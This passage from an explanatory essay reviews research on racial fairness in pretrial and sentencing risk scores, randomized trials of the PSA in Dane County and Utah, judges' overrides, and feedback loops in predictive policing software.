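A needlessly jailed defendant loses the same weeks of freedom whether the cause is a biased threshold or how risk is distributed in the defendant's group. Chouldechova calculated that if a high-risk label lengthens a sentence by a fixed amount, the average sentence among people who would not reoffend differs between groups by that amount times the gap in false positive rates. For groups A and B above, if the label added a year, the average sentence would be almost three months longer for A's non-reoffenders than for B's.

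In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) argues that such gaps matter because error rates bear on how people treat one another, which is usually what fairness concerns. Predictive value, by contrast, bears on what a judge should believe about a person with a given score. When the ratio of false positives to false negatives differs between groups, as it did in Broward, she sees reason to suspect that the data are biased or that the tool is compounding an earlier injustice, though she does not conclude that unequal error rates are unfair in themselves.

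She thinks the most promising remedy is more accurate prediction, even if the tool has to use race to get it. If unstable housing predicted reoffending among white defendants but not Black ones, a tool with access to race could count it only for white defendants. She argues that American law restricts this less than many people assume.

Loi, Herlitz and Heidari hold that people who are equal in whatever justifies unequal outcomes should have the same statistical prospects of benefit or harm, regardless of traits such as race. This principle helps explain the disagreement, because what it requires for jail depends on what justifies detention. If only a person's actual future conduct could justify it, everyone who would stay out of trouble is equal in the relevant way, and false positive rates should match across groups. If the risk that a court can estimate today is enough, the equals are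 people with the same estimated risk, and the principle supports a single threshold. No court can observe future conduct, so any system that detains people to prevent crime must rely partly on estimates. That is a good argument for a single threshold, though it does not compensate people who are wrongly jailed.

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, goes further than the defenders of a single threshold. He argues that of eleven proposed statistical criteria, none except perhaps calibration is necessary for a prediction to be fair. His argument uses coin flips. In a version with the numbers from groups C and D, everyone holds a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads: 10 or 70 percent in C, and 20 or 60 percent in D. Someone reads each coin and predicts heads whenever the chance is above 50 percent. No method could predict better, and it is hard to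 see what anyone could complain about. But the false positive rates, false negative rates, predictive values and overall accuracy all differ between C and D.

Hedden's argument is about predictions, and he accepts that people can use a fair prediction unfairly. He also allows that unequal error rates may be evidence of unfairness, so his position is compatible with much of Hellman's.

*People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarizes a reply by Hertweck, Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi. A coin's chance of heads is a fact about that coin, whereas a defendant's risk score comes from data on other people who resemble the defendant in a few recorded ways. Hertweck and her coauthors argue that the score is therefore a morally different kind of prediction, to which different fairness constraints may apply.

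The reply weakens the analogy. A score of 60 percent may group some people who would have scored 90 percent with others who would have scored 30 percent if the developer had collected more information. The spread of risk that is supposed to explain unequal error rates therefore depends partly on what the developer chose to record. This is a reason to examine how developers build a tool, as the example of the biased official also suggests, but it doesn't show that error rates have to be equal.

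### Whether the base rates are real

All these calculations count a new arrest as a new crime. Chouldechova warns that the two are not the same, citing FBI figures that show police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19 percent of property crimes in 2015. Many people whom an audit counts as not reoffending may have committed crimes without being caught.

Unequal policing can make an audit badly misleading. Suppose that 50 people in each of groups A and B commit a new offense, and the police catch all 50 in A but only 30 in B. The recorded base rates are then 50 and 30 percent, as in the table. If the tool flags B's uncaught offenders as often as the caught ones, it flags 12 of the 20, and these are the 12 people in B who appear in the table as wrongly flagged. Everyone flagged in B has then committed an offense, compared with 60 percent of those flagged in A. The tool is much harsher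 on A, but its flags would look equally reliable for both groups in an audit based on arrests. Because the true base rates are equal, the theorem would not prevent a better score from treating the groups alike on every measure.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, use this problem to challenge the view that requiring equal error rates makes a tool less accurate. If arrests exaggerate the difference between groups, a constraint that makes a tool worse at predicting arrests could make it better at predicting crime. They also say that no empirical evidence supports the presumption that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate, because reliable data exist only on who gets arrested. But the missing data don't show that the rates are equal, either.

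The objection applies more strongly to the original defense of COMPAS, which relied on new arrests of any kind, than to the estimated 7 percent rise in violent crime. Corbett-Davies and colleagues chose violent offenses partly because the racial makeup of people arrested for them is consistent with victims' reports.

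## Comparing algorithms with judges who decide alone

A risk score with unequal error rates could still make a court fairer if the judges were worse without it. Judges also make prediction errors, but no court publishes their false positive rates. To compare judges with risk scores, researchers have to estimate what would have happened if the judges had decided differently.

### The outcomes nobody sees

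Like audits, these comparisons are difficult because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the outcome label exists only for defendants judges selected for release.

One way to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved is to assume they would have acted like released defendants with the same score. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac did this in a simulation of a Virginia sentencing tool that identified low-risk people who could avoid prison. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, who call the exercise tentative, always following the tool would have shortened sentences and reduced incarceration, with slightly more reoffending. The assumption can fail because judges see things the records omit, such as a gang tattoo or signs of remorse. If judges use that information well, the people they jail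 are riskier than released people with the same score, and an algorithm that would release them is more dangerous than the estimate suggests.

Researchers get better evidence when cases are assigned to judges at random. New York City rotates its bail judges through courtroom shifts, and defendants appear soon after arrest, so whether a defendant gets a lenient or a strict judge is largely chance. Lenient and strict judges therefore see similar defendants.

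Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 100 defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 20 miss court. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 17 miss court. A researcher can use an algorithm to pick the 10 riskiest people among the lenient judge's 90. The court already knows which of the 90 missed court. If 7 of those 10 did, jailing all 10 would have left 80 people free, of whom 13 missed court. The algorithm would then have done better than the strict judge at the same release rate, and the researcher would not have had to guess how anyone in jail would have behaved. But researchers still need assumptions to evaluate an algorithm that would release people whom even the most lenient judges jail.

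A comparison can also be unfair to judges if they have goals that the algorithm ignores, which economists call the omitted payoff problem. A sentencing judge may care about retribution as well as risk. Bail allows a fairer comparison because the law gives judges a narrower task. In New York City, they base the decision on whether a defendant would miss court if released. In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) describe this prediction as enormously difficult for anyone.

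### The simulated gains in New York

The best-known comparison is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018). They trained an algorithm on New York records, using a method that builds many decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. They then simulated releasing defendants in order of predicted risk, lowest first. They used the random assignment of judges to deal with selective labels, and tried a range of assumptions about defendants every judge would have jailed.

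In the simulation, the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime. A city could not achieve both reductions in full. The main outcome, misleadingly called "crime", was failure to appear in court, so the 24.7 percent is mostly a reduction in missed hearings.

The gains came largely from consistency. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain, among the riskier defendants, judges' release rates hardly fell as predicted risk rose. Stricter judges jailed extra people from across the whole range of risk, not just the riskiest. Judges also seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of something minor and jailing low-risk people accused of something serious. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model to imitate the judges' decisions, and it did better than the judges.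 A plausible reason is that the model copied their general policy without their day-to-day inconsistency.

Other research on judges is consistent with this. In an experiment by Mandeep Dhami and Peter Ayton, a rule using only two factors best described the bail decisions of about three-quarters of the participants.

Kleinberg and colleagues found that a release rule could be designed to achieve the simulated gains while also reducing racial disparities. Ranking people by risk would not necessarily reduce those disparities by itself, and two later studies suggest that in New York it would have widened them.

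### The racial gap on the same cases

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) studied 595,186 New York cases from 2008 to 2013, decided by 268 judges. The judges released 76.7 percent of white defendants and 69.5 percent of Black defendants. Among cases heard in the same court at the same time, the gap was 6.8 percentage points.

Part of that gap could reflect differences in how defendants would behave if released. The researchers therefore wanted to compare Black and white defendants who would have behaved the same way, where either both would have missed court or been rearrested, or neither would. They call any remaining gap discrimination, whether it comes from prejudice, accurate generalizations about a group, or other factors that correlate with race.

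The researchers could not observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, but they showed that they needed only an average for each race, the share of all defendants who would miss court or be rearrested if released. They plotted each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who did either, then extended the trend to an imaginary judge who releases everybody. The estimated averages were 34.6 percent for white defendants and 43.6 percent for Black defendants. With those averages, they could reweight the released defendants to make the two groups comparable.

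After this adjustment, 4.2 of the 6.8 points remained. Other ways of extending the trend gave 5.4 points, so 4.2 was the most cautious estimate. About 87 percent of the judges released white defendants at a higher rate than Black defendants who would have behaved the same way. For the average gap to disappear, the true misconduct rate among Black defendants would have to be 51.6 percent, far above the estimate. Biased policing is unlikely to explain the result, because if police are quicker to arrest Black defendants for the same conduct, the method overstates their misconduct and understates the discrimination. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates.

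A companion study, *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020), applied the same measure to two algorithms on the same cases. One closely followed the design of Kleinberg and colleagues, and the other was a simpler regression inspired by the PSA. The main algorithm did not use race, ethnicity or gender. The researchers set each algorithm's threshold to release 73 percent of defendants, the same share the judges had released.

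| | Judges | Machine-learning algorithm | Simpler regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| White–Black gap in release rates | 6.8 points | 10.4 points | 9.1 points |
| Gap among people who would behave the same | 4.2 points | 7.9 points | 6.7 points |
| Second gap as a share of the first | 62% | 76% | 74% |

The judges' gap of 6.8 points is adjusted for court and time, but their unadjusted gap was only 7.2 points. On this evidence, replacing New York's judges with either algorithm would have made release rates more unequal. That supports the claim that algorithms add disparity, at least in a hypothetical court that let the software decide.

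It is less clear that the algorithms would have been less fair. The measure compares people by what they would do, so it combines error rates, which usually differ between groups when base rates do. A judge who flipped a coin for every defendant would have no racial gap on this measure. Some of the judges' smaller gap could therefore come from predicting less accurately rather than from treating defendants more fairly. Defenders of a single threshold would add that neither algorithm held Black defendants to a stricter standard of predicted risk.

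It also matters which defendants account for the gap. A rough calculation from the published averages, without the adjustment for court and time, gives these release rates:

| | Judges: white | Judges: Black | Algorithm: white | Algorithm: Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would have stayed out of trouble | 86% | 82% | 85% | 83% |
| Would have missed court or been rearrested | 59% | 53% | 65% | 49% |

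Among people who would have stayed out of trouble, the machine-learning algorithm's gap is no larger than the judges', and the estimates are too uncertain to show whether it is smaller. Nearly all of the algorithm's extra inequality is in the second row, among people who would have gotten into trouble if released. Compared with the judges, the algorithm would have released more of the white defendants in this group and fewer of the Black defendants. Arnold and colleagues likewise found that this group drove their result, and that the gap among people who would have stayed out of trouble was clearly different from zero only at lower release rates. In New York, a complaint like ProPublica's about wrongly flagged people would apply about as strongly to the judges as to the algorithm.

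The companion study also tested how much selective labels matter. When the researchers used only released defendants, as an ordinary audit would, their estimate of the algorithm's gap fell by 1.2 points. That is mildly reassuring about audits elsewhere, though the error could be larger in a court that jails many more people than New York did.

Kleinberg and colleagues' more hopeful result is compatible with these findings. A designer can limit the racial gap by constraining whom the algorithm releases, and their simulation suggests that doing so can keep most of the benefit. But a constraint that sets different thresholds by race would face the legal objections described earlier, and a court that bought an ordinary risk score would not automatically get such a constraint.

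### How often judges are the weaker predictors

The economist Ashesh Rambachan used the same New York data as Kleinberg and colleagues but assumed less about what judges were trying to achieve. This makes it harder to mistake an unusual preference, such as a strong dislike of jailing people, for a bad prediction. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* quotes his main estimate that at least 20 percent of judges make systematic mistakes about the risk of misconduct.

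Rambachan then simulated replacing judges with an algorithm. Results improved when the algorithm made only the decisions where judges made systematic mistakes. When it made every decision, whether results improved depended on how a policymaker weighed jailing people against missed hearings and new arrests. This is a more modest case for algorithms than the 24.7 percent figure alone would support, since an algorithm that corrects one judge's errors may also override another judge's good decisions.

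The advantage may not extend to the simpler tools that courts use, either. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in a randomized trial of the PSA, the score's recommendations produced more errors and more false positives than judges deciding alone.

### Lay people against COMPAS

Laboratory studies avoid selective labels by asking people to predict outcomes that researchers already know. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid recruited 400 people online, showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants from a public COMPAS dataset, and asked them to predict whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. The participants were right 62 percent of the time on average, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS, and their errors had similar racial gaps.

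The similar gaps make it hard to blame unequal error rates on software alone, because people who predict rearrest face the same mathematical constraints as a formula.

The accuracy result is weaker evidence against COMPAS because Dressel and Farid told participants after each guess whether they had been right, so people could learn how common rearrest was and adjust. Bail judges rarely get such quick and complete feedback. Lin and colleagues (2020) revisited the comparison in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* and found that people who got no immediate feedback were considerably less accurate.

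Even without feedback, prediction is easier in the laboratory than in court. Participants read a few relevant facts in the same format every time. A judge may also have to consider a police report, a victim's statement and the defendant's demeanor, some of it useful and some distracting. These experiments therefore probably overstate the accuracy of human judgment when the extra material is distracting, and understate it when the material helps.

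### What full replacement can show about advice

Courts use these tools only as advice, whereas a simulation of full replacement estimates what would happen if judges followed every recommendation. Researchers can use it to find decisions where the advice would be better than the judge's own choice, and to test whether the advice is more or less equal than current practice. To predict the effect of giving judges a score, researchers also need to know which recommendations judges would follow.

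A judge who follows only some of an algorithm's advice can produce a larger racial gap than either the judge or the algorithm would produce alone. Suppose a judge and an algorithm would each release 70 of 100 white defendants and 70 of 100 Black defendants, but they disagree about 20 people in each group. Only the judge would release 10 of them, and only the algorithm would release the other 10. If the judge accepts only the lenient advice about white defendants and only the harsh advice about Black defendants, the court will release 80 white defendants and 60 Black defendants.

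## What changes when judges see a risk score

To learn how judges use risk scores, researchers need courts where judges decide some cases with a score and others without one. Researchers have done this in randomized trials in Wisconsin and Utah. Most of the other evidence compares decisions before and after a state adopted a score, which is weaker because other things in the courts change at the same time.

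### The trial in Dane County

Dane County, Wisconsin, began looking into risk scores in the 2010s, partly out of concern about racial disparities in its courts. In 2017 it introduced the PSA as an experiment with Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure. A clerk numbered cases in order of arrival, and court staff gave the judge a printout only for even-numbered cases. The printout showed the PSA scores, the criminal history behind them, and a recommendation from the county's own chart. With or without it, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job, family or record.

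The judge mainly chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court and costs nothing. The early results cover 1,891 people, counting only each person's first case. The judge gave signature bonds to 75 percent of the people whose scores the judge did not see and 74 percent of those whose scores the judge saw.

Some decisions changed in ways those totals don't show. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compares each decision with the PSA recommendation, which staff worked out even when the judge would not see it. Judges' decisions matched the recommendation in 69.9 percent of cases without the printout and 75.5 percent with it. That difference of 5.6 percentage points, or about one decision in 18, is a better measure of the score's influence than the rate of agreement alone. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that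 judges in the trial followed the recommendations 70 percent of the time, but decisions matched about that often when the judge had not seen the recommendation.

Random assignment helps test whether the decisions became more accurate because it gets around much of the selective labels problem, which here is that we can't observe whether people who had to post cash bail would have been arrested again if given a signature bond. The two groups should contain the same share of people who would be arrested again if the judge gave everyone a signature bond. If fewer people in one group get a signature bond and are then arrested, the judge must have demanded cash from more of the risky people in that group. If more people get a signature bond and are not arrested again, the judge must have made fewer needless demands for cash.

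In the early data, 22.4 percent of people without a score got a signature bond and had a new arrest, compared with 21.3 percent of people with one. Another 52.4 percent of people without a score got a signature bond and had no new arrest, compared with 53.1 percent of people with one. Both differences favor the score, but chance could easily explain them. After adjusting for the defendants' characteristics, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's error rate, either overall or among white or non-white defendants.

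Imai and colleagues tested racial fairness by comparing people who would have behaved the same way under the same bail decision. The score had no significant effect on the gap between white and non-white men, and there were too few women to test for a racial gap among them. There were signs that the score widened the gap between men and women, because the judge seemed to become more lenient toward women and stricter toward the riskier men.

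### What the null result can rule out

"No significant effect" could mean that the effect was close to zero or that the trial was too small to detect it. The published counts allow a rough check. This table includes both men and women and does not adjust for differences in risk:

| | Cash bail without the score | Cash bail with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Non-white defendants | 27.3% (122 of 447) | 26.3% (116 of 441) |
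| White defendants | 23.4% (116 of 496) | 25.0% (127 of 507) |
| Gap | 3.9 points | 1.3 points |

The racial gap in cash bail was 2.7 points smaller when the court saw the PSA score, with a 95 percent confidence interval running from a narrowing of about 10 points to a widening of about 5. The trial is therefore good evidence that showing the PSA to this court did not widen the gap by 10 points. It cannot rule out a widening of 4 points, which would have doubled the existing gap, or that the score eliminated the gap.

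The result has other limits. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) notes that the first analysis covered only one judge. The figures combine all non-white defendants, so an effect on Black defendants alone could be larger or smaller. Finding no added disparity also does not rule out inherited bias. If past policing gave some defendants longer records, those records would have influenced the judge whether or not the judge saw the printout.

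The early data covered about 40 percent of the cases in the trial. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the final results, which the researchers gave the county in January 2024. The score again moved decisions modestly toward its recommendations. Among people with a new-arrest score of 5 out of 6, for example, 45 percent got signature bonds when the court saw the score and 58 percent when it did not. But the researchers found no significant change in new arrests, missed court dates, days in jail before trial or their measures of racial fairness. New arrests occurred in 28 percent of cases with the score and 27 percent without it.

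Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA did a poor job of separating higher-risk from lower-risk people in Dane County, and cash bail seems to have had little effect on what defendants did. They estimate that only about 5 percent of defendants would get into trouble on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If that is right, even an excellent score could not have reduced new arrests much by changing who got cash bail. This would not explain the lack of a racial effect on the bail decisions themselves, because a score could change those decisions whether or not bail works.

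### When the recommendation is harsher than the judge

The small effect in Dane County may have been fortunate for defendants. In the cases without a printout, the recommendation was cash bail 37 percent of the time, but the judge demanded it only 25 percent of the time. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated what would have happened if the court had followed every recommendation. Because no court had done so, they could calculate only a range of possible error rates. They still concluded that the recommendations would have led to more needless cash bail than the judge's own decisions.

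The pattern was especially strong for non-white defendants. For them, following the PSA's recommendations would have produced significantly more errors overall when the outcome measured was a new arrest. This counts against replacing the judge with the PSA and suggests that the judge's freedom to ignore it protected some non-white defendants.

It is less clear that the score itself is at fault, because a more lenient local chart would have turned the same scores into fewer recommendations for cash bail. When the researchers gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a general-purpose language model, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail, it was also harsher than the judge.

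### A larger trial in Utah

In Utah, the judges were harsher than the PSA. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial with 9,855 defendants in four counties. The judges made their first decision about release online, from the case file, without a hearing or arguments from lawyers. The researchers randomized by person, so a defendant whose first case came with a PSA also had one in any later case during the trial.

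The PSA recommendation was release without cash bail for about two-thirds of defendants. Judges who did not see it released only 18.3 percent of defendants without cash bail, compared with 23.6 percent for judges who did. With so many cases, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. When the recommendation was release, seeing it raised the share of people released without cash bail from about 20 percent to 28 percent, so judges still rejected most of the lenient recommendations.

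Based on the published percentages, about 16 percent of defendants whose judges saw no score were arrested again within two years, compared with about 17 percent of those whose judges saw one. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. Whether the score improved decisions depends partly on values. Imai and colleagues found that the more harm a person thinks cash bail does, the stronger the case for showing judges the PSA.

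About 55 percent of the Utah defendants were not white, but these figures aren't broken down by race. They show that a score can make judges more lenient, but not which groups benefited. The racial gap might barely change if judges accepted lenient recommendations equally often for everyone. But if they accepted them more readily for white defendants, the score would widen the gap even while helping people of every race. Research on an earlier reform in Kentucky suggests that this is a realistic concern.

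### Kentucky's reform and the racial gap

A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail and made release without money bail the default for people with low or moderate scores, though judges could still decide otherwise. The law professor Megan Stevenson compared decisions before and after the change. Judges initially became more lenient, especially toward the low- and moderate-risk defendants the law was meant to help. But Stevenson told The Intercept (2020) that "judges were going back to their prior ways," and the outlet reports that more than half of the increase in leniency had disappeared by the start of 2016.

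Judges in Kentucky faced no penalty for ignoring the score, and they seem to have relied on their own judgment more as time went on. This is almost the opposite of a common fear about automated advice. The American Judges Association's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2017), a blog post introducing Stevenson's paper, warned that for some people the tools had become a substitute for judgment. Judges elsewhere have departed from official advice even more often than in Kentucky. *Judging Risk* reports that a federal court found judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from the pretrial agency's release recommendations as much as 66 percent of the time.

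Kentucky's reform benefited white defendants more than Black defendants. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), the economist Alex Albright found that this was partly because judges in counties with a larger white population changed their decisions more.

Suppose a rural court has 80 white defendants and 20 Black defendants, while a city court has 20 white and 80 Black. Both courts release half of each group, so there is no racial gap. The state then introduces a risk score. The rural court follows it and starts releasing 70 percent of each group, while the city court ignores it. Together, the two courts now release 66 of 100 white defendants and 54 of 100 Black defendants. The reform has created a 12-point gap even though each court still releases its Black and white defendants at the same rate.

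Albright's other reason was that judges responded differently to the same score, and were more likely to override the recommendation of release for a Black defendant with a moderate score than for a similar white defendant. *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices*, an article in Criminal Legal News that wrongly credits the study to Stevenson, quotes the explanation that judges treated "moderate" as low risk for white defendants and as a sign of higher risk for Black defendants.

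A new recommendation can also create a racial gap where none existed. Suppose a judge demands cash bail from every defendant with a moderate score. Because of a new recommendation, the judge then releases 60 percent of the white defendants in that category and 40 percent of the Black defendants. Both groups are better off, but the change has created a 20-point gap between them. Whether someone supports the reform might depend on whether they care more about how many Black defendants are in jail or about equal treatment.

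The two explanations call for different remedies. A state could address differences in how counties respond by getting more courts to follow the recommendations. To address how judges interpret moderate scores unequally, it would need to look at individual overrides.

This evidence is weaker than evidence from a randomized trial. The 2011 law changed several things at once, so it is hard to separate the effect of the score from the effect of the new default. Albright compared defendants who looked similar in the court's data, but judges may have known things about them that the data left out. Still, the finding about counties does not depend on knowing why individual judges overrode the score.

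### Overrides in Virginia, and which ones help

In 2003, Virginia introduced a risk score for diverting people from prison. In a brief on Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) stress that the effects of such tools depend heavily on how judges use them. Their later study of Virginia found that judges often overrode the score and that its influence fell over time.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found a pattern in the judges' overrides. A defendant's age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient sentences than the score alone would suggest. Being Black was associated with longer sentences. They consider this a sign that judges may be biased against people outside their own group, but it could also reflect facts about the cases that the researchers could not see.

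Even if the overrides were biased, the score did not necessarily make sentencing less equal. Judges who override a score to the disadvantage of Black defendants might have treated them just as harshly, or more so, before the score existed. The pattern of overrides cannot show whether the racial gap in sentencing changed, though it can help explain a change.

These findings also don't justify banning overrides, because judges can have good reasons to disagree with a score. For example, a judge may see youth as a reason for mercy, while many formulas add points for it, and Black defendants receive those points more often. Forcing judges to follow such a formula could widen the racial gap.

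Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang used the random assignment of cases to compare the bail decisions of 62 judges, and found that some judges did better than an algorithm when they overrode it. To find out why, they collected further details from case reports, including aggravating circumstances, homelessness and out-of-state addresses.

The better judges were much less likely to release people accused of violence against an adult, or people whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The weaker judges were much more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although an address does little to predict whether someone will get into trouble before trial. Adding the further details to a model made it better at predicting the better judges' decisions but worse at predicting the weaker judges' decisions. This suggests that the better judges were using relevant information that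 the algorithm lacked, while the weaker judges were reacting to distractions. The study covered only 62 judges, so this evidence is tentative.

The finding helps explain why results differ between places. In Dane County, the judge's overrides seem to have spared some non-white defendants needless cash bail, while in Kentucky, judges used overrides more often against Black defendants. Whether overrides narrow or widen a racial gap depends on which judges make them and what information they rely on.

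### The same score in the laboratory

In a courtroom, it is hard to prove that a judge reacted to a defendant's race rather than to something else about the defendant. Laboratory studies give researchers more control, but the participants are usually members of the public whose decisions don't affect anyone's liberty. In one study by Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

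Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people to predict how defendants would behave before trial, and showed some of them an algorithm's estimate. People who saw the estimate made more accurate predictions than those who did not, but they still did worse than the algorithm alone. Seeing the estimate also reduced false positives for both Black and white defendants.

However, seeing the estimates tended to raise participants' risk predictions for Black defendants and lower them for white defendants. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the racial difference appeared among high-risk defendants. So a tool can reduce one kind of error for both groups and still lead people to treat the groups less equally.

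Green and Chen's result makes Albright's account of Kentucky more plausible, because it shows that people can respond differently to the same kind of advice depending on a defendant's race. But it is weak evidence of how large the effect is in court, where judges have experience and colleagues, and their decisions can be appealed.

### What the reviews conclude

Two systematic reviews have examined what happens when courts and other agencies adopt these tools. One, by Jodi Viljoen and colleagues (2019), covered 22 observational studies and found that the tools were associated with less incarceration and slightly less reoffending. The odds ratio for incarceration was 0.63, which corresponds to locking up about 30 of every 100 people where a court would otherwise lock up 40. The odds ratio for reoffending was 0.85, which corresponds to a drop from 30 percent to about 27 percent.

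Viljoen and colleagues rated the overall strength of the evidence behind those figures as low. They judged that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of statistical bias, meaning that something other than the tool could have produced the result. For example, a county that adopts a risk score may also hire more public defenders or stop jailing people for minor offenses. A researcher who simply compared the years before and after would credit the score with the effects of those changes too.

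Lawson and colleagues (2024) reviewed 21 articles for effects on racial and ethnic disparities. They found little evidence that the tools had a disparate impact, but they also noted a shortage of high-quality studies. This is evidence against confident claims that risk scores generally make courts more unequal. It is much weaker evidence that the scores are harmless, because even the Dane County trial, with random assignment and almost 1,900 people in its early data, could not have reliably detected a 4-point change in the racial gap.

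## Predictive policing in simulations and in real cities

Patrol software's forecasts help determine which crimes the police record, and those records go into the next forecast. Risk scores have a milder form of this problem. How much the feedback loop makes policing more unequal depends on which crimes a department forecasts and what officers do when they reach the predicted locations.

### A loop between two neighborhoods

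Suppose two neighborhoods, North and South, have the same amount of crime, and a patrol that spends a day in either one finds one offense. Police used to spend more time in North, so their database has 60 offenses from North and 40 from South. The department has one patrol and sends it each day to the neighborhood with more recorded offenses. On the first day the patrol goes to North, finds an offense and adds it to the database. The count is now 61 to 40, so the patrol returns to North the next day. After 100 days the count is 160 to 40, and North appears to have 80 percent of the crime. Nobody falsified any records, but South's count stayed at 40 because the patrol never went there.

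A more cautious department might divide its patrols in proportion to the records, spending 60 of the 100 days in North and 40 in South. The count would then be 120 to 80, so North would still appear to have 60 percent of the crime. The old imbalance would persist without growing. PredPol sends officers to the highest-risk boxes, which is closer to what the first department does.

In both versions, officers discover all the crime themselves. If people in South phone the police about burglaries whether or not a patrol is nearby, South's count keeps rising and the feedback loop weakens. Much of the dispute over predictive policing is about whether the software counts crimes that officers discover or crimes that residents report.

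### Drug crime in Oakland

The best-known simulation is by Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve*. They could test PredPol's method without the company's help because its founders had published the formula. For each box on the map, the predicted rate of crime at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the box's long-run background rate, and the sum adds a temporary boost for each earlier crime, with tᵢ the time it happened. The size of the boost depends on θ, and ω sets how fast it fades. If θ were 0.3 and ω were 0.1 per day, a burglary would at first add 0.03 crimes a day to the forecast for its box, and about half that a week later. The formula treats a recorded crime the same way whether a resident called the police or an officer came across it on patrol.

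To find out whether police records were skewed, Lum and Isaac compared them with a measure of crime that did not come from the police. They chose drug use because a national health survey asks people about it. They combined the 2011 survey with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents that matches Oakland's demographics, to estimate how many drug users lived in each square of a grid. The estimates were fairly even across the city, apart from differences in population density, but two largely non-white, low-income areas, around West Oakland and International Boulevard, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

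They then ran PredPol's formula on the police department's drug records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each square. It mostly flagged areas that were already overrepresented in the records. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about equal across races. This step involved no feedback, so it demonstrates only the bias inherited from the records.

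To simulate feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find 20 percent more crime wherever the software sent them, and added those extra crimes to the next day's data. The predicted crime rate in targeted places then climbed further and further above the rate elsewhere. This shows what would happen if patrols found more crime, but Lum and Isaac had no measurements of what patrols in Oakland would have found.

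Critics objected that people do not always use drugs at home, so a map of where users live may not match where drug crime happens. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that most drug use takes place indoors, and that about 65 percent of the incidents in the data involved possession rather than selling. This reply is incomplete because indoor drug use is the hardest for a patrol to see. Even a fair department would record more drug crime where people carry drugs on the street. Still, the difference in street use would have to be enormous to explain a 200-fold gap in arrests.

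PredPol's main objection was that it did not forecast drug crime. Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* quotes the company's explanation that drug laws "can be selectively enforced in different neighborhoods or by different officers". PredPol was in effect agreeing with Lum and Isaac about drug records but denying that the problem affected its customers. The problem did affect some customers, since The Markup, a technology news organization, later found nearly 9,600 PredPol forecasts of drug-related offenses for Piscataway, New Jersey.

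### Why patrols run away to one area

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) calculated the long-run outcome of such a loop in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. In their model, one officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn contains a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each in B. Every day someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and sends the officer to the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that color goes into the urn.

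When the areas have the same crime rate, A's final share of patrols depends partly on chance. It follows a beta distribution whose shape depends on the starting number of balls of each color. With 60 red and 40 black balls, A's final share averages 60 percent and usually falls between 50 and 70 percent. The department never learns that the crime rates are the same, however long the process runs.

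When the rates differ even slightly, one area eventually gets all the patrols. Suppose a visit to A has a 10 percent chance of turning up a crime and a visit to B has an 11 percent chance. If half the balls in the urn are black, then on average 52 percent of new balls will be black. Once 60 percent are black, an average of 62 percent of new ones will be. The percentage of black balls is always higher among the new balls than among those already in the urn, so B's share keeps growing toward 100 percent, even though B has only slightly more crime.

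The starting records don't affect this final result. If A had a history of heavy policing but slightly less crime than B, A would eventually lose its patrols. But by a rough calculation from the model, if A started with 60 records and B with 40, B would catch up only after almost 7,000 recorded crimes, which would take well over a century at about one discovery every ten days. Past records would still have a strong influence over any period that matters to a police department.

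Ensign and colleagues also ran the model on the Oakland data, gradually discarding old records. The two areas with the most drug records had 609 and 379 past incidents, and an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day. The first area would have received 57 percent of patrols if they had been allocated in proportion to crime, but in the simulation it eventually received all of them.

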